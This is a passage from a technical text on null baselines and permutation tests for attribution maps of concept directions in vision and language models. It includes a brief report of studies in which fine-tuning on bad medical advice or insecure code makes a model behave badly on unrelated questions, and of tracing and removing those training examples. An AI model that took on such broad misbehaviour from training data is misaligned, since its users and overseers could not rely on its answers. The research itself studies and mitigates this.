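The dictionary features were more disruptive on average than the isotropic directions in all four cases, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had feared. At layer 8 of Llama, this changed the conclusion. The chosen feature had more than twice the effect of the isotropic directions but a smaller effect than most random dictionary features. The choice of null can therefore reverse a result, but four cases, all about names, are too few to show that isotropic nulls are generally too easy a test.

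Lee and colleagues only needed a control feature's direction, so they ignored whether the feature was active on the text. Activity matters in an attribution check because an active feature probably represents something in the input, so its map ought to be focused. Inactive features are closer to absent concepts. The tester should therefore sample from the two groups separately and use the dot product with the feature's direction as the target in both, because an inactive feature's own activation is zero and leaves nothing to attribute.

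A random feature may also be related to the concept, or nearly duplicate the chosen feature, so the tester should check the cosine between the two features. Even features selected separately for different concepts can be identical. In three of the nine layers that Lee and colleagues studied, their procedure picked the same feature for names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. In those layers, a tester who used the "phone number" feature as an off-concept direction for "name" would have compared a direction with itself.

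### Directions orthogonalised against the concept

Overlap with the concept is easy to remove from any of these nulls. If c is the unit concept vector and z is a null from another family, compute

v = z − (z · c)c

and rescale v to unit length. Henry used the same subtraction to remove concept directions from activations. The result is exactly perpendicular to c and otherwise keeps the character of the family that z came from. It answers whether the map's focus survives when the null has no component along the concept vector.

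Subtracting the concept component barely changes isotropic directions in a wide layer, because their cosines with the concept direction are already close to zero. The subtraction matters most for sign-flipped directions. If their maps lose focus afterward, the focus came from the concept component they still contained.

A direction perpendicular to c can still carry the concept, because c is only an estimate. If c has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction the network uses, a vector perpendicular to c can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with that direction. Activations along perpendicular directions can also be correlated across inputs. For example, if beards and neckties often appear together in a set of portraits, activations along the "beard" and "necktie" vectors would be correlated even if the vectors were perpendicular. To remove this correlation as well, the tester can project z onto the subspace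 perpendicular to both c and Σc, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

The subtraction also removes the justification for the label-shuffling test, which works because the real vector could have been one of the draws. This is no longer possible once every null is perpendicular to the real vector. The tester should therefore report the original sign-flipped results alongside the orthogonalised ones.

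### An order of use

It makes sense to start with the nulls that take the least compute and are easiest to beat, since a concept map that doesn't beat them needs no further testing.

1. Start with isotropic directions. If the concept's map looks like theirs, it provides no evidence about the concept.
2. Next, use random weighted sums of activations. A map that beats isotropic directions but not these probably shows what the layer represents strongly.
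3. For a trained probe, add vectors trained on two random example sets. Failing here means that the fitting procedure can produce an equally good map from noise.
4. If a dictionary exists for the layer, compare with features that are inactive on the input. They are a harder test than arbitrary directions because training has already selected them as useful.
5. Finish with shuffled labels or flipped signs, with the signs balanced if possible, and plot each null map's focus against the absolute value of its cosine with the concept. If only the high-cosine draws are focused, they are probably showing the concept itself, and orthogonalising them should remove the focus. If low-cosine draws are focused too, something else in the examples is enough to produce the map.

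A vector for "striped" could outperform all of these null directions and still respond just as strongly to dots, since none of them represents a similar texture. Testing for that requires an off-concept direction, fitted by the same procedure to pictures of dots.

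## How to measure focus and test it against the null

A tester with one map for "striped" and 99 null maps for the same photograph can reduce each map to a single number and count how many null maps score at least as well as the "striped" map. This is faster than comparing a hundred heatmaps by eye, and less open to bias from knowing which map ought to look good. The number can measure either concentration or semantic focus, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

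### Measures of concentration

Measures of concentration usually start by turning the scores into shares of the total, ignoring sign:

pᵢ = |Aᵢ| / Σⱼ |Aⱼ|

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) measures how complex an explanation is by the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one part has all the attribution and log n when n parts have equal shares. Dividing by log n gives a scale from 0 to 1, which allows comparisons between maps with different numbers of parts.

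The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, runs the other way. Sort the shares from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍ₙ₎. Then

G = Σₖ (2k − n − 1) p₍ₖ₎ / n

The Gini coefficient is 0 for an even map and (n − 1)/n when one of the map's n parts has all the attribution. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, counts low entropy and a high Gini coefficient as signs of a concise explanation. A simpler measure is the sum of the k largest shares, though the result depends on k.

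None of these measures uses the positions of the parts, so shuffling a map's patches around the image would leave all three unchanged. They also don't reliably measure how noisy a map is. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing noise tends to concentrate a map, but that no concentration measure ranked attribution methods in the same order as noise did.

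### Measures of semantic focus

For semantic focus, let M be the set of parts marked as expressing the concept. The simplest measure is the share of attribution inside M, which is the sum of pᵢ over the parts in M. Another is intersection over union. Take the set T of the k highest-scoring parts and compute

IoU = |T ∩ M| / |T ∪ M|

The earlier four-part example shows how these measures can disagree with concentration. Only part 2 expresses the concept.

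| Map | Entropy (bits) | Gini | Largest share | Share on part 2 | IoU, top part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept: (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Null: (2, ½, −½, ½) | 1.66 | 0.32 | 57% | 14% | 0 |
| All on part 1: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Even: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 25% | 25% | Four-way tie |

The null map's absolute shares are 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Its entropy is (4/7) log₂(7/4) + (3/7) log₂ 7 = 1.66 bits, so it is more concentrated than the even map. But only a seventh of its attribution lies on the concept's part, compared with a quarter for the even map. The map in the third row matches the concept's map on all three concentration measures but puts no attribution on the concept's part.

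If a map spreads attribution evenly over the image, its share inside M equals the fraction of the image that M covers. A share of 60% is therefore no better than an even map's if the dog fills 60% of the picture. Comparing the map with null maps for the same image accounts for this, because M is the same for every map.

Across many images, the AUROC measures how well a score, such as the share of attribution on the object in the picture, separates maps for present concepts from maps for absent ones. It is the fraction of present–absent pairs in which the present concept's map scores higher, with ties counting half. If three present maps score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 and two absent maps score 0.6 and 0.3, the present map scores higher in four of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Bilgiç and colleagues applied the same idea to pixels instead of whole maps.

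### Concept localisation maps

*Probing the Probes* used pictures with outlined objects to measure the share inside the region for concept vectors from ResNet-50. Its concept localisation maps score each position by v · mᵢ, plus an equal portion of the probe's constant b. The paper kept only the positive scores and computed the fraction of their total that fell inside the object's outline. This fraction averaged 0.161 for ordinary linear probes, so about 84% of the positive attribution fell outside the object.

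The 0.161 figure is hard to judge because the paper's comparison has no row for an even map or a random direction. It would be better than an even map's score if the objects filled a tenth of the picture on average, but worse if they filled a fifth.

A second kind of vector, trained to make its map match object outlines, scored 0.231. The measure closely resembles this training objective, so a suitable null would be vectors trained the same way on outlines assigned to the wrong pictures.

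The paper also shows why a probe's accuracy can't replace a measure of focus. For each of 148 concepts, the researchers collected pictures that lacked the concept but that the original probe had misclassified as containing it. They then trained a new probe with these pictures as its positive examples. None of the new probes' training pictures contained the concept, yet the probes identified it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals. The two sets of vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

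Both kinds of probe probably relied on things that accompany the concept. Replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures reduced the ordinary probes' accuracy from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Some maps showed what the probes had learned instead. Those for "building" often highlighted an upper corner of the photograph, possibly as a clue that the picture was taken outdoors. Such a map is concentrated but has little semantic focus.

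Some vectors, such as random directions, have no trained constant b. For these, *Probing the Probes* projects the average activations of the positive and negative examples onto v and sets b to minus the midpoint of the two projections. A tester can apply the same rule to the concept vector and every null direction so that all the maps have a comparable zero level.

### The permutation test

With a measure chosen, the test has four steps:

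1. Fix the measure, including any threshold, smoothing or choice of k, before looking at the maps.
2. Compute the score of the concept's map.
3. Compute the scores of N null maps for the same input, treated in exactly the same way.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null maps that score at least as high) / (1 + N).

If two of 99 null maps score at least as high as the concept's map, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. Lower entropy means more concentration, so for entropy the tester counts the null maps that score at least as low as the concept's map.

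The formula works because a concept vector drawn from the null family would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. Ignoring ties, its chance of ranking in the top three out of 100 would be 3%. The added 1 in the numerator counts the concept's own map. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for permutation tests under certain conditions, including that the random draws differ from one another and from the original arrangement.

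Leaving out the added 1 makes results look stronger than they are. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) found that published p-values from such tests were mostly too small by about 1/N. Without the added 1, p can even be zero, which makes it useless for later adjustments. For example, multiplying p by the number of tests to allow for repeated testing would still give zero.

The number of null maps also limits how small p can be. With 10 null maps, p can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so the test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes tests of this kind for interpretability research generally, gives minimum values of 0.048 for 20 null draws and 0.0099 for 100.

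If 3% of the null family is at least as focused as the concept's map, p settles near 0.03 however many null maps the tester draws. p measures how unusual the concept's map is within that family, not how focused it is, so the tester should also report the concept's score alongside the median and range of the null scores.

Some measures of explanation quality don't suit this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests evaluating attribution methods by how well their scores predict the effects of actual interventions. For an attribution map, this could mean replacing each patch and recording how much the activation along v changes. This tests a method's accuracy well, but an accurate method would do just as well for a random direction, so a high p-value would not count against the concept.

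### A test with a positive control

In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) applied a null test to maps for questions about spatial relations, such as whether a cup is to the left of a bottle. To check whether a map is organised around the reference object (the bottle), they divided the area around that object into eight sectors, added up the attribution in each, and measured the angle between the sector with the highest total and the true direction of the other object.

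On 300 pairs of objects from COCO photographs, random scores gave an average error of 94.2°, close to the 90° expected by chance. The best attribution method for the main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, had an error of 49.4°, so the maps may partly reflect the spatial relation in the question.

To check this, Tan and colleagues recomputed the directions from centres other than the reference object. The attribution maps stayed the same.

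| Centre | Average error, COCO pairs | Average error, Visual Genome pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference object | 58.1° | 54.4° |
| Random position | 54.0° | 50.4° |
| Background position | 49.0° | 49.6° |

The true centre did no better than the alternatives (one-sided permutation tests, p ≥ 0.93), so an error well below 90° is not evidence that the map is organised around the bottle.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this null. If a map highlights only the cup, the attribution will point towards the cup from any centre, so the test would find no advantage for the bottle even if the model had used the bottle to choose what to highlight. Shading only the target object's box gave an error of just 15.0° on the COCO pairs, so a map can do very well on this measure without representing any relation.

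Changing the attribution target avoids part of this problem. The paper computed maps for each of the four possible answers on the same image, and the sectors hardly changed. The score for whether the maps followed the answer was 24.9%, compared with 25% for chance. The paper cautions that the gradients for the four answer tokens may be correlated, which would make the maps similar whatever the model had learned.

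The positive control used artificial maps that mixed a signal at the target object with a signal pointing 90° away from it. When the second signal made up 30% of the mix, 63% of the maps followed it, and at 50%, 88% did. The measure can therefore detect a direction when the map contains one. But the artificial signal bypassed both the model and the attribution method, so this control can't show whether the method would have picked up a spatial relation that the model used. Testing that would require a model known to use one.

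### Many inputs and many layers

A tester who runs a separate test on each of 100 photographs should expect about five results below 0.05 by chance. Averaging the measure over the photographs and running one test per concept is usually better. The tester then has to apply each null direction to all the photographs, just like the concept vector.

Drawing new null directions for each photograph can make an ordinary concept vector look exceptional. Suppose half of all random directions put 60% of their attribution on the dog in any picture, and the other half put 20% there. A concept vector that averages 60% is then unremarkable, because half of the random directions also average 60%, and p is about 0.5. But if each null average is taken over 100 photographs, with a new direction for each, it will be close to 40%, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. The concept vector then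 appears to lie ten standard deviations above the null.

Searching across layers causes a similar problem. If a tester tries 12 layers and reports the best one, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 null directions per layer.

Alternatively, the tester can apply the same search over layers to the null. For each null draw, the tester computes the score in every layer and keeps the highest. The tester then compares the concept's best score with these maxima. If the null comes from shuffled labels, one shuffle can supply the null vectors for all the layers.

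*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used this approach to search a dictionary of features for differences in average activation between two groups of inputs. The largest difference was 31.55. In 200 runs with shuffled labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p < 0.005.

The paper used raw differences because dividing each difference by its standard deviation gave larger values for shuffled labels than for real ones. With shuffled labels, the standard deviations mostly reflected reconstruction noise. A tester who standardises focus scores separately within each layer or each null draw could have the same problem.

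### Sign, rescaling and blank maps

The processing that software applies between computing an attribution and displaying the map can change the focus score considerably. For the null map (2, ½, −½, ½), taking absolute values puts 57% of the attribution on part 1. Keeping only positive scores puts 67% there, or 0% if the direction is reversed.

Either absolute or positive scores can be appropriate. *Playing the network backward* compares absolute scores because its randomised networks may reverse the sign. Positive scores make more sense for a map meant to show evidence for a concept. Unlike the concept vector, a random direction has no meaningful sign, so the null set should include both orientations.

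Multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't change its shares, but adding a constant to every value does. Bertolini and colleagues measure sparsity by rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 and taking the average, so a lower score means a sparser map. The null map above scores 0.45 if the tester rescales the signed values and 0.25 if they take absolute values first.

The shares of a blank map are undefined because the total in the denominator is zero. Positive-only shares are also undefined when every score is negative. *Playing the network backward* gives constant maps a similarity of zero by convention, but in a test of focus, scoring blank null maps as zero can bias the comparison in the concept's favour.

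If all the patches in an image have similar contribution vectors, their scores under a random direction will tend to be all positive or all negative. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so nearly half of the null maps could be blank. If blank maps get a focus score of zero, the concept's map beats them as long as it isn't blank. The tester should report how many null maps were blank and compute a second p-value from the rest.

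### An audit of heatmaps for AI-image detectors

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, found both kinds of unusable map while auditing heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated product photographs. In one run, a method intended for transformers returned blank maps for all 100 images because the software didn't supply the gradients it needed. In another, a version of Grad-CAM returned blank maps for 7 of 200 edited photographs.

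RISE, which hides random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output, failed less visibly. It returned a map for all 200 photographs, but only five maps contained any positive attribution. In four of those five (80%), the brightest point fell inside the edited region. This was the highest rate of any method, so a table that omitted the other 195 maps without saying so would have made RISE look best.

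Kuturin and colleagues report two sets of results. The first covers only usable maps, and they report how many there were. In the second, blank maps, maps without positive attribution and images that the detector wrongly classified as real all score zero. They wrote this rule into their code before running anything.

The second set measures the whole system, including the detector. The best map's score fell from 0.466 to 0.200, mostly because the detector caught only 75 of the 200 edited photographs.

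The audit also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It compared 17 maps with a map of random noise. Two of the 17, a bright blob at the centre of the picture and a map of the picture's edges, did not depend on the detector either. For each map, the audit blurred regions in order of their scores and recorded how far the detector's output fell. It also measured how well the scores picked out edited pixels (average precision) and how often the brightest point lay inside the edited region.

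| Map | Advantage over noise when blurring | Average precision | Brightest point in region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 0.170 | 7.5% |
| Centre blob | +0.037 (interval includes 0) | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edge map | +0.015 (interval includes 0) | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 | 0.466 | 44.0% |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Pool decomposition | +0.045 | 0.138 | 24.0% |

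By average precision, the region ensemble, the paper's own method, scores far above random noise but only slightly above the centre blob, which does well because people tend to edit objects near the middle of a photograph. The edge map has the highest score in the last column. A random-noise map is therefore too easy a comparison for semantic focus. Maps for null directions are harder to beat because they come from the same network and can share its bias towards prominent objects, but a centre blob is still worth adding.

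The blurring test ranks the methods differently. Occlusion clearly beats noise on this test, although its average precision is far below the centre blob's. Pool decomposition, which traces the score through the detector's final pooling step, also beats noise on the blurring test but is worse than noise at picking out edited pixels. A detector may use statistical traces spread across the image, so a map can correctly show what the detector uses without outlining the edit.

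Twelve of the 17 maps beat noise in the blurring test on edited photographs, and eight did on fully generated ones. None beat noise on edited photographs with an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 such photographs as real. The methods and test procedure were the same, so the earlier failure doesn't show that the methods never work. A null check can fail for the same reason on an input where the concept barely activates.

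With the earlier detector, two of 26 comparisons over both kinds of image had 95% intervals that excluded zero. We would expect about one by chance, so the authors don't treat the two as a finding. The full set of 368 edits came from only 217 scenes, so they grouped photographs with the same background when computing uncertainty. This widened the intervals by 5% to 64% compared with treating each edited image as a separate unit.

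The annotated regions also had faults. They marked the areas that an editing tool was asked to change, but for one image generator, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region. A map that highlighted those real changes would lose points.

Display settings also affected the results. Removing the weakest 80% of the background from the region ensemble's maps raised the share of attribution inside the edited region from 28% to 48%, but lowered average precision from 0.486 to 0.434. A tester who filtered only the concept's map this way could create a difference from the null without changing the attribution method or the direction.

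### Human and model judges

Some concepts, such as "festive" or "run-down", are hard to outline in a picture, unlike a dog. For these concepts, a person or a vision-language model can judge whether a map highlights the right parts of the picture, as long as the judge doesn't know which map belongs to the concept.

*Probing the Probes* warns that people who train a vector for a named concept are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to question such vectors less than unlabelled ones, whose meaning they have to work out from the evidence. Someone viewing a map titled "striped" may look for stripes near the bright patches, but dismiss a similar pattern as an accident when the map is titled "random direction".

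A blind test could show the judge a photograph, the word "striped" and ten unlabelled maps in random order, one of them the real map for "striped" and the other nine null maps. The judge picks the map that best matches the word. A judge who guesses would be right one time in ten. Over 20 trials, each with an unrelated concept and a different photograph, that judge would get two right on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time.

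Twenty photographs of one concept would give weaker evidence, because all the answers would depend on the same concept vector. The judge could instead rate each map from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and the tester could put the ratings into the permutation formula. Coarse ratings produce many ties, which count against the concept.

The maps must not reveal their origin in other ways. They need the same colour scale, smoothing and resolution, and the tester should remove or include blank maps under a rule chosen in advance. File names and image formats can also reveal a map's origin to a model. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues trained scored 0.9999 out of 1 at separating real from generated photographs, largely because the two groups had different file formats. When they saved the generated images in the same format as the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254. A model judge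 could separate concept maps from null maps in the same way if different scripts had saved them.

This is a particular risk for judges trained on the task. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, describes one study that trained a classifier to tell real explanations from random ones. Success would show that the two sets differ, but the difference might be unrelated to the concept, for example if real maps are smoother.

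The judge also needs a positive control, so the tester can mix in a few artificial maps that follow the object's outline exactly. If the judge can't match these to the word, then its failure to recognise the concept's map is uninformative. Repeating some maps in a different order shows whether the judge's answers are consistent.

The person who analyses the results should also be blinded. Whoever chooses the threshold, the layer or which photographs to exclude should do so before learning which maps are null. Otherwise those choices can favour the concept even when the judge is blinded.

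## Null checks for directions inside language models

The same null check applies to text, with tokens in place of image patches. A language model has a separate activation vector for every token, so the tester must choose which token's activation to use as the target. A few tokens also have activations so large that they can dominate the map of almost any direction.

### Maps over tokens

A readout map scores each token i by v · hᵢ, the projection of its activation hᵢ onto the direction v. It shows where in the text the direction is active. A traced map starts from the activation at one target position, usually the last token, and traces it back to earlier tokens. In a model that processes text from left to right, tokens after the target position can't affect it, so they score zero for every direction. The tester should leave them out when measuring focus.

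In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention. For each token i, an attention head adds αᵢWhᵢ to the activation at the target position, where αᵢ is the attention weight, W the head's learned weights and hᵢ the normalised activation. If the tester holds the attention weights fixed, the token's score for direction v through that head is v · αᵢWhᵢ. This score is linear in v, so the earlier derivation applies, and a random direction tends to highlight tokens with a large attention weight and a long Whᵢ. A heatmap of the attention weights alone doesn't depend on v, so it is the same for every direction.

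Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, drew token maps for probes in BERT. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence, trained a probe on the average, and scored each token by the dot product of its vector with the probe's gradient. They drew no maps for random directions, but their maps changed with the property being probed. For a probe of whether the object is singular or plural, the highest-scoring tokens included "a", "an" and the ending "s". For a probe of sentence length, they were the full stop and the marker that ends the input in the upper layers.

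Another null check used an input without the concept. A probe for swapped neighbouring words gave high scores to the swapped words in a sentence, but showed no such pattern on the original sentence.

The sentence-length result is harder to interpret. Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that the final tokens retain information about position, and their plots of these tokens' vectors support this. But averaging could produce the same map without any such information. Each sentence has one end marker, so in a sentence of N tokens the marker makes up 1/N of the average. If its vector is nearly constant, a probe can estimate N from that vector's weight in the average.

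### Tokens with very large activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. These activations always appeared in the same two of the layer's 4,096 coordinates. Which tokens had them varied by model.

| Model | Tokens with massive activations |
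|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, GPT-2, MPT | The first token |
| LLaMA2-7B | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" or "of" |

Adding a start-of-text marker can change which tokens have massive activations. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them on the first punctuation mark rather than the first token, but adding the marker moves them from the punctuation mark to the start of the text. The tester should therefore use the same markers for the concept's map and the null maps.

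These studies measured activations and attention, not attribution maps, but we can work out what a random direction's readout map should look like. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest activations were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the affected coordinates keep an almost fixed ratio. The four values fit this if the first two belong to one token and the last two to another, since the ratio within each pair is about 1.7. The two tokens' vectors would then be about 3,040 and 930 long, compared with about 26 (0.4 × √4096) for an ordinary token if its coordinates have a typical size of 0.4.

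In a text of 20 tokens, the two tokens with long vectors would account for about 89% of the expected absolute attribution under a random direction. After rescaling, the other 18 would be almost invisible. The fixed ratio also makes these two vectors nearly parallel, so their scores have the same sign for almost any direction.

A good concept vector can have the same problem. Suppose a toxic word has a cosine of 0.3 with a toxicity vector, so it scores 26 × 0.3, or about 8. If the vector's weights on the two special coordinates are no larger than average, the longest token still scores about 3,040/64, or 48, in absolute value. The toxicity map would look like a null map even though the vector picks out the right word.

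The long tokens are important for the model's performance but carry little information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the activations to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The activations act as constants that the model needs. A map that highlights the first token may therefore show the size of its contribution correctly but be useless for locating a concept.

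Subtracting the long token's average vector helps only partly. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations varied across texts with standard deviations of 141 and 83, so the vector left after subtraction typically has a length of about 160, still six times that of an ordinary token's vector. It is safer to exclude such tokens from both the concept's map and the null maps, using a rule fixed in advance. Massive activations appear in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and persist until about layer 30 of 32, so if they make the first token bright, it should brighten and then fade at those depths.

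For traced maps, the result depends on how the method handles normalisation. Each block of the model divides a token's vector by its length before using it, so doubling the vector doesn't change what the block computes. Later blocks also add very little to a long vector relative to its length. Gradient times activation measures the effect of scaling a vector up or down, so in the middle layers it should give a token with a long vector a score near zero for almost any direction. A method that treats the normalisation as a constant leaves out this cancellation and can give the same token a large score.

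The way a concept vector is fitted can also let tokens with very large activations distort it. Suppose the tester averages activations over all the tokens of each text, and texts with the concept have 20 tokens while the others have 25. A constant activation of 2,557 on the first token adds about 128 to the first average and 102 to the second. The difference of 26 is far larger than a typical activation of 0.2, so the "concept" vector may mostly measure text length.

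### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit and colleagues trace the activation along a direction back to sparse features inside the model. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, has four steps:

1. Collect 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it. Using 80% of each, subtract the average last-token activations in a layer to get the direction.
2. Replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute that reproduces their outputs as sums of a few features. A feature from one layer can contribute to the outputs of later layers.
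3. Run the model on a text, hold attention, normalisation and the other nonlinear steps constant, and compute how much each feature contributed to the activation along the direction.
4. Keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect. These form a graph, with arrows for one feature's influence on another.

They compared this graph with an ordinary one for the next token. Disabling the features found only in the toxicity graph more than halved the toxicity score without changing the next token. For sentiment, the score fell from 28.31 to −12.11, again with no change to the next token.

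Concept and output are less separate than this suggests. The two graphs share about 166 features. Disabling these lowered the toxicity score to 36.50, slightly further than disabling the 190 features found only in the toxicity graph, and changed the next token in 38% of cases.

The paper doesn't include a null direction. Every target is one of the four fitted concept directions, and neither the main text nor the appendices report a run with a random direction or one fitted to shuffled labels. The paper does use 200 random shuffles, but to test whether a graph's shape predicts a probe's accuracy.

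Testing null directions would help interpret the ablation results. The method selects features because they contribute to the score, so disabling them should lower the score for any direction it traces accurately. A random direction in a wide layer is nearly perpendicular to the directions that determine the next token, so disabling its features might often leave the token unchanged too. It is therefore useful to compare the share of the score lost per disabled feature for the concept direction and for null directions in the same layer.

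The same applies to the paper's finding that accurate probes have more concentrated graphs. For toxicity and sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, a few features accounted for more of the total influence in layers with accurate probes than in layers with inaccurate ones. The difference was not statistically significant for reasoning and truthfulness.

A model given 35 measures of graph shape predicted probe accuracy well (rank correlation 0.91). But each test held out only about a fifth of the combinations of concept and layer, so neighbouring layers could stay in the training data. This makes prediction easier, because graphs in neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features from the early middle layers on. In a stricter test on an unseen concept, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma-2-2B, but ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 in Llama-3.2-1B.

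Concentration may therefore accompany good probes in some models. To find out whether it is related to the concept, the tester would need graphs for random directions in the same layers. If those graphs become more concentrated in the same places, the concentration comes from the layer rather than the concept.

### Concept Influence

An attribution can also run over training examples instead of tokens. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, estimate how much each example in a fine-tuning dataset contributed to a model's activation along a direction. The score of a training example z is

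I_v(z) = ∇S_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇S_v(x) is the gradient of the activation along v on a test text x, with respect to the model's weights. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on example z. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which accounts for how changes in different weights interact. Ordinary influence functions use the gradient of the loss on a test answer in place of ∇S_v(x).

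This score is linear in v, so each training example has a contribution vector, as a patch or a token does. A random direction will tend to put examples with long contribution vectors at the top and bottom of the ranking. The loss on these examples is often very sensitive to the weights, whatever the examples are about.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on datasets in which half the answers were ordinary and half were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. A language model then rated how evil the retrained model's answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence lowered the rating more than removing those ranked highest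 by ordinary influence functions.

A method that scores each example by the dot product of its activation with v was about 20 times faster. On a real collection of conversations, training on the 5% of examples that it ranked safest gave an evil rating of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for training on the full dataset, and both gave the same score for following instructions. On the dataset of faulty maths solutions, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

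The retraining results are stronger evidence than a plausible-looking list of examples. But the paper compares four attribution methods and doesn't describe ranking by a random vector, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to "evil". The two halves of each dataset differ in many ways, and a random direction can pick up some of these differences. If the average contribution vectors of the two halves are as far apart as the typical spread within each half, a random direction will typically separate them by about one standard deviation. That gives an AUROC of about 0.76, or 0.24 if the direction points the other way.

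Comparing the examples by topic is also informative. For a test answer about revenge that also mentioned legal matters, ordinary influence functions highlighted topics such as tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence highlighted slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Concept Influence's top topic scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top topic from influence functions, but this ratio is not informative because one score measures changes in an activation and the other measures changes in a loss.

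### Probes trained on random labels

Before drawing a map, the tester can check the direction itself against a null case. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, barring coincidences such as duplicates. A perfect fit to a training set that small is therefore not evidence that the probe has found the concept. If the tester shuffles the labels among the examples and retrains the probe, its accuracy on new examples should fall to chance.

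Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. In the control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can then do well on new sentences by memorising words, even though the labels have no linguistic meaning. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity suggests that the probe may have learned the task on its own instead of reading out something the model had already computed.

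The control task is also a useful null for attribution maps. A direction fitted to random word labels should produce sharp, repeatable maps that highlight the words with one label. If "toxicity" maps highlight slurs just as sharply, this shows that the direction responds to particular words, but not that the model represents an intention to harm.

Palit and colleagues trained a toxicity direction on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences. They argue that the shared topic forces the probe to detect harmful intent. But the wording still differs within each pair, so the probe could be detecting particular words instead. Two features from the model's first layer, one that responds to insults about intelligence and one that responds to expletives and slurs, explained much of the toxicity score.

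### Sparse features without training

Sparse autoencoders need a similar control, because people usually judge their features by whether the texts that activate them share a recognisable theme. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated labelling system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained models.

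One likely reason is that the text already has structure. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a feature can respond consistently to one word or a group of words. The feature's label may be accurate without describing anything the model learned.

Random baselines can also score above zero because of how a measure works. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that ranks a model's components by importance. The benchmark keeps more and more of the top-ranked components, measures how much of the original behaviour returns, and takes the area under the curve. A random ranking restores almost nothing with half the components but necessarily restores everything with all of them. The area under the curve between those two points, treated as a triangle, is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so an attribution method that scores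 0.25 does no better than a random ranking.

### Null clusters that scored like real ones

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for groups of features that might together represent a model's uncertainty between several possibilities. For three possibilities, the activations would fill a triangle. Each corner would represent certainty about one possibility, and the points in between would represent mixtures.

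Levinson grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B by their directions and found 13 clusters with a suitable shape. For comparison, he divided the features into random groups and kept the three that passed the same screening. He then ran the same tests on both sets.

| Test | Real clusters | Null clusters |
|---|---|---|
| How much next-token predictions differ between corners, relative to within corners | 1.017 to 1.987 | 1.108 to 1.329 |
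| Success in steering the model's text towards a corner | 0.118 to 0.419 (8 clusters) | 0.150 to 0.358 |
| Position in the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature | 5 of 13 | 0 of 3 |

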